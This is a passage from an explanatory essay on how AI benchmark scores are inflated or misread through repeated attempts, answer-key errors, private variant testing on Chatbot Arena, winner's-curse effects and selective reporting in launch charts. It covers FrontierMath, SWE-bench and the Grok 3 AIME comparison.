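Burnham used the shrinking gains to estimate a ceiling for the models of the time. Further runs might add a point or less from GPT-5 and about 6 points from ChatGPT Agent, and Burnham guessed that all the other models might add another 6. Adding these to the 57% gave about 70%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that no two models would solve the same new problems. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems themselves, Burnham estimated that the models could not solve the remaining 20% or so.

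Single models now score far above 70%. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set. In September, OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which would correspond to solving 40 of the 41 private problems now in that tier. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also lists Astra as the record holder on its combined index of mathematics benchmarks. These results don't refute the forecast, which concerned the models of October 2025. But the new scores come from a different version of the test, and the reason for the new version does undermine the forecast.

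In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, the share rose to 42%, more than four times what Burnham had allowed for. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected version repaired 123 problems in those tiers and dropped 5. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem in which a mistake in the statement changed the right answer, so several models that had correctly solved the problem as written got no credit.

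The old private set therefore had only about 160 to 170 sound problems in Tiers 1–3, and models had already solved 165 problems by October 2025. The two sets were not identical, because a model can sometimes match the answer key on a faulty problem. Still, the models may have solved much more than 57% of the sound problems. The ten problems that remained unsolved after 100 more tries are also less informative than they seemed. If errors were as common among them as in the whole benchmark, about four were faulty, and the true number is probably higher because faulty problems are more likely to stay unsolved. Burnham's 70% may have been the right ceiling for scores on the old test, but it was probably an underestimate of how much of the mathematics those models could do.

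Burnham had proposed that later gains in score would show better reliability if they came entirely from problems that some model had already solved once, and a real advance in capability if they came from problems that no model had solved. Epoch AI kept a count of the Tier 4 problems that any model had solved, out of 48 private problems in the old version. The table combines its October 2025 results with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the GPT-5.4 report.

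| One run of | Problems solved | Already solved by some model | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 17 | 1 |

Up to and including GPT-5.4 Pro, most of the successes were on problems that some earlier run had already solved, as we would expect from Burnham's reasoning. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting together solved 38% of Tier 4 problems, the same share as a single run of GPT-5.4 Pro.

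The later jump must have been different. Fable 5's score of 87% on Tiers 1–3 is about 248 of the 285 private problems in the corrected version. Models had solved only 165 problems by October 2025, so at least 83 of Fable 5's successes were on problems that no model had solved by then. On Tier 4, models had solved 20 problems when GPT-5.4 came out, so at least 16 of Fable 5's 36 successes were on problems still unsolved at that point. It isn't clear how many of these successes reflect new ability, because Epoch AI had repaired up to 123 problems in Tiers 1–3, and scores rose for all models as a result. Epoch AI didn't separate old solves from new ones when it released the corrected version.

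The any-model count was thus a fair guide to what the next models would solve, but not an upper limit on what later models could solve. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor bounds what the model can do after more training. Training may make rare successes common, but it can also produce solutions the old model would never have found.

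### Predicting many tries from few

Running a model thousands of times on every problem is expensive, and the usual formula for pass@k doesn't avoid this because it needs at least k samples per problem. In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict the results of up to 10,000 tries from far fewer. They were partly interested in safety, because a request that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will still get through regularly when millions of people use the model.

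Earlier researchers mostly drew a straight line through the first results on logarithmic scales and extended it. Kazdan and colleagues show that this goes wrong because the points come from the same samples, so they are not independent evidence, and because some points are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also follow a different trend from the later part. In their tests, the method often predicted success rates above 100%.

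They instead estimated how solve rates are spread across problems. Their method assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits the curve to how often the model succeeded on each problem. They then used the curve to calculate the expected share of problems solved after any number of tries. They also gave each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. This concentrates the budget on the hardest problems, which determine the result after many tries.

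Kazdan and colleagues checked the predictions against existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from MATH, Code Contests (a set of competitive programming tasks) and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests on which a "success" means that the model complied. With a total budget of 10,000 samples, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, their method was more accurate than the older ones across the models and datasets. They could not clearly isolate the benefit of the new sampling rule on real data, although it helped considerably on some artificial data.

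The method's weak point is its assumption that solve rates follow a beta distribution. This gives every problem some chance of success, however small, so it always predicts that the model will eventually solve everything. On FrontierMath, a beta distribution that matches GPT-5's results for one and two runs predicts that the model will solve 52% of the problems within 32 runs, but it solved 46%. (Kazdan and colleagues would use far more than two points, and a fit to more runs would do better.) A problem with a wrong answer key has a true solve rate of about zero, and no beta distribution can represent a block of such problems. The method is most reliable where success is possible on every item, which may be closer to the truth for harmful requests than for a benchmark with undiscovered errors.

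### Averages with credible intervals

Other researchers would stop using pass@k to rank models. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ranked 11 models after running each 8 times on mathematics competition problems. The ranking changed after a ninth run and had changed again by the 16th. On the 2025 AIME competition, it had still not settled after 80 runs.

Their replacement assumes that, before any testing, every solve rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If a model then gets c of N attempts at a question right, its estimated solve rate is (c + 1)/(N + 2), and its score is the average over all questions. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true score. Suppose a test has 30 questions and a model gets each right in 7 of 10 attempts. Its score is 67%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. At the threshold Hariri and colleagues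 suggest for roughly 95% confidence, another model with a similar standard deviation would have to score about 5.6 points higher or lower to show which model was better.

When models have the same number of attempts, the new score ranks them in the same order as the plain average, so its main benefit is the interval. With very few attempts, the score can mislead because it is pulled towards 50%. For example, a model that fails a question on its only attempt still gets a third of a point. The interval also doesn't account for luck in the choice of questions, which can be large on a competition with 30 problems.

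Hariri and colleagues found that averages gave a stable ranking of models in fewer runs than pass@k did, both in simulations with known solve rates and on four competitions. This is a good reason to use averages for comparing models that will answer once. Pass@k is still useful when someone has a reliable checker, because they may do better with the model that has the lower average. In such cases, pass@k needs its own interval.

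### Succeeding every time

Pass^k is the chance that a model succeeds on all k tries, whereas pass@k requires only one success. For one task with solve rate p, pass^k is p^k. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 tries, but it has only a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20. The measure became common after Yao and colleagues used it in 2024 for τ-bench, an agent benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do, in contrast to the optimistic pass@k. The paper also criticizes many agent evaluations for reporting only pass@1, often from one run, and for seldom giving the number of runs.

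Current agents still complete far more tasks at least once than they complete every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 tasks in simulated business workflows. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but its estimated chance of completing a task all 20 times was only 17.6%. The figures were 86.8% and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 89.4% and 10.9% for the small Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of completing a task all 20 times, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra was close behind at 46.9%, though it ranked fifth on single tries.

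Astra's single-try success rate was 58.3%. If it had that rate on every task, it would succeed on all 20 tries only about once in 50,000 times. Its all-20 rate of 46.9% therefore shows that its successes are concentrated on tasks it almost never fails. Kimi-K3's successes are much less concentrated. These all-20 figures are slightly high because the paper calculates them from each task's observed success rate, so a task with 19 successes in 20 tries still adds 36% of a full point.

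Results are similar with fewer tries. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores are two to three times as high when agents need to succeed at least once in three tries as when they need to succeed in all three. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), the gap depends on the kind of task as well as the agent. Thirteen agents had three attempts at each analytical task, in tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's two scores were equal, so it either succeeded in all three attempts at a task or failed in all three. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents did not get any task right all three times, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks.

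An agent can thus get a low all-k score because it can't do some tasks or because it does some erratically, and these problems need different fixes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. A checker and a few retries may be enough for the tasks it sometimes solves, but the tasks it never solves require a better model or a better tool, such as web search for ChatGPT Agent.

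Retrying also requires that failed attempts do no harm. A programmer can throw away a broken patch, but an agent that sends the wrong refund or overwrites a customer's record changes the starting state for the next attempt. In such work, Kimi-K3's 93.9% shows which tasks it can complete, but a company gets the result of one attempt at a time and can't pick the good ones unless it can test each attempt before it takes effect.

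## Audits of public leaderboards

Readers of a public leaderboard usually can't tell how many versions of a model a developer tested, because the board shows one score per model and leaves out the versions the developer dropped. Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate from the outside how much selection and luck raise the top scores. Most of the debate has been about Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public votes.

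### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Researchers from several universities launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

A model's average win rate would depend on which opponents it happened to face. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that its founders adopted in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Each model i has a strength β_i, and the chance that a voter prefers model i to model j is

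1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of votes, and one 200 points ahead should win 76%. The method can also compare two models that voters never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C.

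The ratings involve luck because each model gets a limited number of votes. For a model that faces equally strong opponents and has no ties, the standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. These errors are small compared with the whole scale but not with the gaps between neighboring models. In a sample table from LMArena's open-source rating software, *Arena-Rank*, six models fall within 12 points of each other, from OpenAI's o3 at 1079 to an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1067.

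### Private tests before Llama 4

In spring 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a few developers had been privately testing many versions of their models on the Arena, with the option of publishing only the best. The study drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the board. The paper discloses this and explains that the study began when the researchers noticed that voters were seeing a Cohere model less often than its commercial rivals.

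The Arena's published data left out private tests, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They found 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that can process images, for a total of 43.

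These counts are good evidence of heavy private testing, but they are not exact. A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of the Arena's own experimental systems named OpenAI or Google as their maker, and the researchers had to correct for that. At least four of Meta's 27 models gave only one to four identifying answers each. Two names could also refer to the same model. On the other hand, a sample of about 150 battles a day probably missed some private models, and the researchers could not attribute 14 of those they found.

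Nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how the 27 versions scored, so the count doesn't show how much Meta gained. The researchers estimated the possible gain with a simulation and a live test. In the simulation, the versions had an average rating of 1200, and picking the best of 20 raised the published rating by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper conflicts with the text, giving a gain of about 100 points for only ten versions.

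For the live test, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the Arena they were identical. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

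The 17-point gap between the identical copies is unremarkable. Each rating had a margin of error of about ±21 points, and two identical models with such margins would differ by about 12 points on average. Publishing the higher of the two ratings would overstate the model's true rating by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance because it is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one of the larger versions. But the paper describes those two ratings as the "extreme ends" of the scores, so a typical gap may have been smaller.

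### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that even this would fade as new votes arrived. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the Arena simulated many identical submissions, using its own data to set up the simulation. The result is plausible because, with a standard error of 6 points, the best of 50 equally good models would be rated about 14 points too high on average, and ties between models would lower that slightly.

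The paper and the Arena get different numbers mainly because they make different assumptions about how much the variants differ. The best of 20 variants will be about 50 points above the average if their measured ratings have a standard deviation of 27 points. For the best of 50 to be only 11 points above the average, the standard deviation must be about 5, which is roughly what luck alone produces after 3,000 votes. Luck could produce a standard deviation of 27 only if each variant had fewer than 200 votes. Most of the 50 points in the paper's simulation therefore probably come from real differences between variants, which the Arena's simulation leaves out by design.

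The Arena had raised a related objection to the paper's first version, in which the researchers drew ratings from a bell curve whose width they had chosen. The revised version simulates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, but the gain still depends on how varied the simulated models are. The Aya-Vision-32B test is the only direct evidence on that point, and it covers only one pair from one company.

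The sides also disagree about whether a gain from real differences between variants is a distortion. The Arena considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. This is right for someone choosing a model to use, because a version that voters really prefer will still be preferable after release. But letting developers pick their best variant makes comparisons between them less fair. In another of the paper's simulations, a developer with weaker models on average overtakes a stronger rival because it can choose among several variants while the rival submits only one.

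Even the Arena's own estimate of the excess due to luck, 11 points, is enough to change a model's rank. Adding 11 points to the lowest of the six models in the sample table would move it past at least three of the others. How quickly the excess shrinks depends on whether the Arena keeps the votes from private testing. If it pools 3,000 of those votes with 2,000 new ones, an excess of 11 points falls to 6.6, and reaching 1 point would take 30,000 new votes. If it counted only the new votes, the excess would disappear at once, because the rating would be a fresh measurement of the released model.

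### When voters prefer a version that users don't get

New votes can correct for luck, but they can't show how good the released model is if people voted on a different version. Meta's entry on the board in April 2025 was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it had customized to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customization clearer and that its reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The Arena then added the downloadable version to the board.

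Private tests also give a developer data to train on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that running three variants instead of one raised the researchers' share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

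The Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, so the experiment is not direct evidence about human votes. That is a fair limit on what the number shows, although the paper reports a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena ratings. In a statement that The Decoder quotes, the Arena also called it "a positive thing" if private testing helps models suit people's preferences. That depends on how closely voters' preferences match what users need. A model that learns to please voters may get a higher rating without becoming better at mathematics or programming.

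Singh, Nan and colleagues kept their main claims after the reply. At the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, they again presented the counts of private models, the simulation of the two developers and the live test.

### The current rules on private testing

Private testing is now open and routine at the Arena. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public models. The Arena maintains that it treats all developers alike and that it never had a secret policy, since it published rules for such tests in March 2024. It also notes that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

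*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting private tests, for example to three variants at a time. The Arena adopted neither recommendation. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025 did not yet include this label.

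The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, let developers test several variants under anonymous names, as far as the Arena has capacity. The Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, unless the developer withdraws it earlier, and gives the results to the developer privately. If the developer then releases a model it has tested this way, the Arena labels the model's rating as preliminary until "enough" new votes have come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be the newest version of the rules, also includes this label.

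The new label is broader than the one the Arena had promised, because it applies even if a developer tested only one variant. It is also vaguer, because the rules no longer give a number of votes. The rules set no fixed limit on variants and don't require anyone to publish how many were tested, so a reader who sees a preliminary rating knows that private testing took place but not whether the developer chose from 2 variants or 50. At the minimum of 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would start out with a rating about 20 points too high.

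The Arena has done more about the problem Llama 4 exposed. A developer that wants its model rated on the leaderboard before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once the Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hold back the score.

### How many hidden variants a lead could survive

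Outsiders can't correct a score for the number of variants if that number is secret. In September 2026, Yang and Chen instead asked how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. Their approach resembles the "file-drawer number" in psychology, the number of unpublished studies showing no effect needed to overturn a published finding.

Yang and Chen first divide the lead by its standard error. If two equally good models take the same test once, the first will beat the second by more than 1.64 standard errors only 5% of the time, so a larger lead counts as evidence that the first model is better. They then assume the case in which luck could inflate the lead most, where the developer has tested k variants, each exactly as good as the rival, and published the best. They calculate how often the best variant would lead the rival by at least the observed amount. The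 largest k for which this happens no more than 5% of the time is the largest number of variants the developer could have privately tested with the lead still counting as evidence that its model is better.

That number depends on how similar the variants are, which outsiders don't know either. Yang and Chen therefore repeat the calculation for different levels of similarity and plot the results as a sensitivity curve. For example, a point at 17 variants and a correlation of 0.56 would mean that the lead survives up to 17 hidden variants if the scores of every two variants have a correlation of at least 0.56. The lead would not survive 27 variants at a correlation of 0.56. The curve doesn't estimate how many variants the developer tested.

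Similar variants raise the lead needed to count as evidence less than independent ones do. For 27 independent tries, the lead must exceed about 2.9 standard errors. Yang and Chen found that 27 correlated variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent tries, or about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors. The threshold is lower because the variants' scores tend to be too high or too low together, and an unlucky score for their shared rival helps them all equally. The more alike the variants are, the closer the equivalent number of independent tries is to 5.

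The similarity between variants is hard to measure even with access to all of them. Yang and Chen tested five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (1,319 mathematics problems). Across all questions, the versions' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between their scores on a leaderboard that weights the benchmarks equally was only 0.46, because 91% of the random variation in those scores comes from GSM8K, where the versions were much less alike. That correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as randomly sampled. Whether the correlation is 0.46 or 0.92 may greatly change how many variants a developer could try before chance could explain a lead.

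They applied the method to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, whose first version ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They had question-by-question results for 395 of these models. Of the 394 leads of one model over the next, 391 were below the usual threshold of 1.64 standard errors, even before any adjustment for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The table shows the three leads that passed the threshold and two from near the top of the leaderboard's second version.

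| Lead held by | Size in standard errors | Convincing if the developer tested one version? | If it tested 27, however alike? | If it tested 27 with correlations of at least 0.56? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, rank 1 | 2.61 | Yes | No | No |
| Version 1, rank 2 | 3.26 | Yes | Yes | Method doesn't apply |
| Version 1, rank 3 | 1.81 | Yes | No | No |
| Version 2, rank 1 | 2.44 | Yes | No | No |
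| Version 2, rank 4 | 3.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method doesn't apply to the second row because the model and its rival are too similar. The lead in the first row would survive 27 hidden variants only if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other inputs. The actual correlations are unknown. When Yang and Chen measured the lowest pairwise correlation in sets of comparable scores, the highest value they found was 0.79.

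In a ranking of 395 models, most neighbors will have scores too close for any test of ordinary length to separate, so the figure of 391 out of 394 is less damaging to the leaderboard than it sounds. A model may still be clearly better than another 50 places below it, but the audit shows that moving up one place means almost nothing. It also suggests that hidden variants weren't the main problem there, because ordinary noise was enough to make nearly all the leads unconvincing. Nobody has documented 27 hidden variants on this board, and Yang and Chen took the number from the Arena as a reference point.

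A lead that passes the test shows that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the rival, but not necessarily the one it published. The calculation assumes that the developer fixed its list of variants before testing, so it doesn't cover a developer who looks at the first scores, trains new variants in response and tests again, as the Arena's private results would allow. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of variants and a record of when they fixed the list.

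### Luck without hidden variants

The winner's curse inflates the top score on a leaderboard even if every developer submits one model and hides nothing. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues estimated the size of this effect on 14 public benchmarks with a method called RULER, which requires only a table of which systems solved which tasks.

For SWE-bench Verified, the table had 500 software bugs and 173 systems, each a model with its surrounding software. RULER draws 268 of the 500 bugs at random, with repeats allowed, and ranks the systems again on that draw. It then compares the new winner's score on the draw with its score on all 500 bugs. The score on the draw is usually higher, because the system won partly by being suited to the bugs drawn. Xu and colleagues repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess and scaled it down to fit a test of 500 bugs. Because each draw uses the same bugs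 for every system, the method automatically accounts for similarity between systems.

RULER's draws have to be smaller than the original test. If each draw had 500 bugs, every gap on the real leaderboard would count as a true difference, including gaps due to luck. Smaller draws vary enough by chance to reorder nearly equal systems, as a new set of bugs would.

Two systems, both using Claude Opus 4.5, shared first place in February 2026 after fixing 396 bugs (79.2%). Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high and adjusted it to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place system, which had fixed two fewer bugs, came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also calculated a range of plausible ranks for each system and grouped systems whose ranges had a rank in common. The top group contained 13 of the 173 systems when the ranges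 covered 80% of the draws, 24 when they covered 95%, and 29 when they covered 99%.

Benchmarks with few tasks had larger adjustments.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Adjusted score | Systems in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 of 14 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |
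| WildBench | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.4 points before the adjustment and 0.7 after it. In simulations of SWE-bench Verified with known true scores, the adjustment cut the average excess from 1.4 points to 0.2. The adjusted score of 78.3% is therefore a better estimate than 79.2%, but the adjustment leaves most of the noise, and adjusted scores were still typically off by about 1.5 points in either direction.

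The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of these gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Each bug is worth 0.2 points, so each of those seven records came from fixing at most four more bugs than the previous leader. None of them is good evidence on its own that the new leader was better. Together they may still reflect real progress, since a series of small gains is less likely to be luck than a single one. The comparison is approximate because Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation from the models competing in early 2026, and it may have been smaller for the earlier records, with fewer close rivals.

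RULER's estimate doesn't include the effect of deliberate selection, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. It takes each published result as given and estimates only what would have happened with other tasks. A developer who ran a system ten times and submitted the best run would add a separate error. If the system solved 30% of the 500 tasks about half the time and was consistent on the rest, the best of ten runs would average 1.9 points above a typical run. RULER couldn't detect this error because the other nine runs aren't in the table. For the same reason, its 0.9-point estimate isn't evidence that anyone did anything wrong.

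### A search for signs of tuning and selective reporting

Developers are largely free to choose which benchmark scores they report. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected the scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and found a score for only 10.3% of the possible combinations. Most of the gaps may exist because older models came out before many of the benchmarks and nobody runs every test on every model. But readers can't tell whether a given score is missing because it was bad.

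*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains one of the few attempts to detect tuning or selective reporting across the industry. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, place each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, or report only flattering results, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others.

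The test used benchmarks from 2024 onwards. At least one of eight large developers had published a score on nine of them, and none of the eight had reported scores on ten others. Models' measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the gap each time. Gaps as large as the real one were fairly common, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37 and an average of 0.22, so the result was not statistically significant.

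A gap of 0.12 units still amounts to two or three months of progress, since the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. On the same scale, GPT-5 was only 0.14 units ahead of o3, its predecessor at OpenAI, and the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of each other. The effect was in the direction expected from tuning, but the test was too weak to distinguish it from chance.

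A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that the gap would have been significant only if it had reached 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress. A real effect would have had to be worth about six to eight months for the test to detect it four times out of five. The result is therefore decent evidence against the view that advertised scores mostly don't reflect real capability, but it is compatible with a modest boost. It also averages over many models, so heavy tuning by one developer could go undetected.

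The way the benchmarks were grouped weakens the test further. A benchmark counted as advertised if just one developer had reported it once. The two groups may also test different skills, and that difference could hide an effect of tuning or be mistaken for one. Google DeepMind funded the work and was one of the eight developers whose reporting was in question, so the same caution applies as with Cohere and the Arena, although the researchers published their code.

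The test is least informative about repeated runs and hidden versions. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA-Diamond, so a developer who picks the best of ten runs for its own announcement doesn't change those scores. Where a model had several scores from different set-ups, the researchers kept the highest, so their data also contain some best-of-many selection. If that selection raised scores equally in both groups, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

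## Launch claims, showcase results and public perception

Far more people see the charts AI companies publish when they launch a model than read leaderboard audits. In February 2025, a chart from the launch of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, set off the best-known public argument about how to count a model's attempts.

### The Grok 3 chart

The chart put two versions of Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the 2025 AIME. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives Grok 3's score as 93.3% "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", meaning a majority vote among 64 answers to each problem. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reports that the smaller Grok 3 mini's 90.8% came from the same kind of vote. The score shown for o3-mini-high came from single tries.

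OpenAI employees objected that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's own 64-answer score, according to Inside Telecom's *xAI’s Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. TechCrunch noted that those charts compared only OpenAI's own models.

Grok 3 scored 77.3% on a single try. A month later, Google's launch table for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed that figure beside 86.5% for o3-mini-high, and put Grok 3's 93.3% in a separate row for multiple attempts. Voting across attempts had turned Grok 3's 9-point deficit into a 7-point lead. These figures don't show which model would have scored higher if voting had been used for both. The 2025 competition had 30 problems in two papers, so o3-mini-high needed only about two more right answers to match Grok 3's voted score.

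xAI had less need of the vote elsewhere. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on the 2024 AIME, on GPQA and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The uneven comparison reversed the order on one benchmark out of the four.

xAI disclosed in its text that the 93.3% came from a vote, but attached no such label to Grok 3's 84.6% on GPQA. Google's table listed the 84.6% under multiple attempts too, with 80.2% for a single attempt. xAI also told readers that they could use Grok 3's reasoning by pressing the "Think" button, which returns one answer. Someone with an AIME problem could ask 64 times and take the most common answer, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A simple vote doesn't work for essays or travel plans, so a single-attempt score like the 77.3% was more relevant to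 most of what people ask a chatbot.

### What launch tables disclose

Google's separate rows for single and multiple attempts were a good solution. Google defined a single attempt in its notes as one without majority voting or parallel runs, so readers could compare results obtained in the same way. It left the multiple-attempt cells for Gemini empty.

Anthropic took another approach at the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It reported a score of 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified and a "high compute" score of 79.4%, and explained the difference in a footnote. For the higher score, the system made several attempts at each bug and discarded those that broke the project's existing tests. A scoring model then chose among the rest. Anthropic said the selection used no hidden tests. A programmer with a suitable scoring model could follow the same procedure, so the 79.4% meets most of the requirements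 for a fair claim. But Anthropic did not give the number of attempts in the footnote, so readers can't tell how much computation the extra 7 points required.

An incomplete description of how a score was obtained can leave more than a few points unexplained. In December 2024, when most rival models solved around 2% of FrontierMath, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for the released model the following April. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, a stronger harness or a different subset of the problems. OpenAI had mentioned "aggressive" settings for computation at the announcement, but this was too vague to show how much of the 15-point gap came from selection and how much from a difference between the models.

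xAI's own practice has changed since Grok 3. In August 2026 it launched Grok 4.6 with a table of ten benchmarks and four models. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), a blog post whose author had expected cherry-picking, quotes the footnote: rivals' scores are "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". Seven of the ten top scores belonged to rivals. This is selection against the company that published the table. If a rival has several scores on record, taking the highest flatters it slightly. The rule still leaves a reader guessing about set-ups, because a rival's best public score may come from its most expensive one.

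For agents, the harness can affect scores as much as the number of tries. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Developers also sometimes leave out tasks. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 bugs because of problems with its infrastructure. A model that fixed 70% of the 477 would score 67% if it had failed on all of the other 23, so even an omission not meant to inflate a score can raise it by more than the gap between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

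Labs sometimes fully disclose how they produced a result, but usually only for individual benchmarks. At the GPT-6 Astra launch, OpenAI gave both single-try and four-try results for SRE-Bench, but its best ARC-AGI-3 score depended on a harness that the previous model's score had not used. Independent testers can be consistent more easily because they use one procedure for every model. In *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes a set of open research problems, Epoch AI commits to running each model four times per problem, with a limit of a million output tokens per run. A launch table could give the same information in one line per benchmark.

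### Selection sold as a product

Companies increasingly build repeated attempts and selection into their products. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 together with Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version that sets several agents to work on one question and combines what they find. Scientific American reported that on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools such as web search, while Heavy scored 44.4%. Tools therefore added about 13 points and the extra agents about 6, so attributing the whole gap between 25.4% and 44.4% to the extra agents would overstate their effect.

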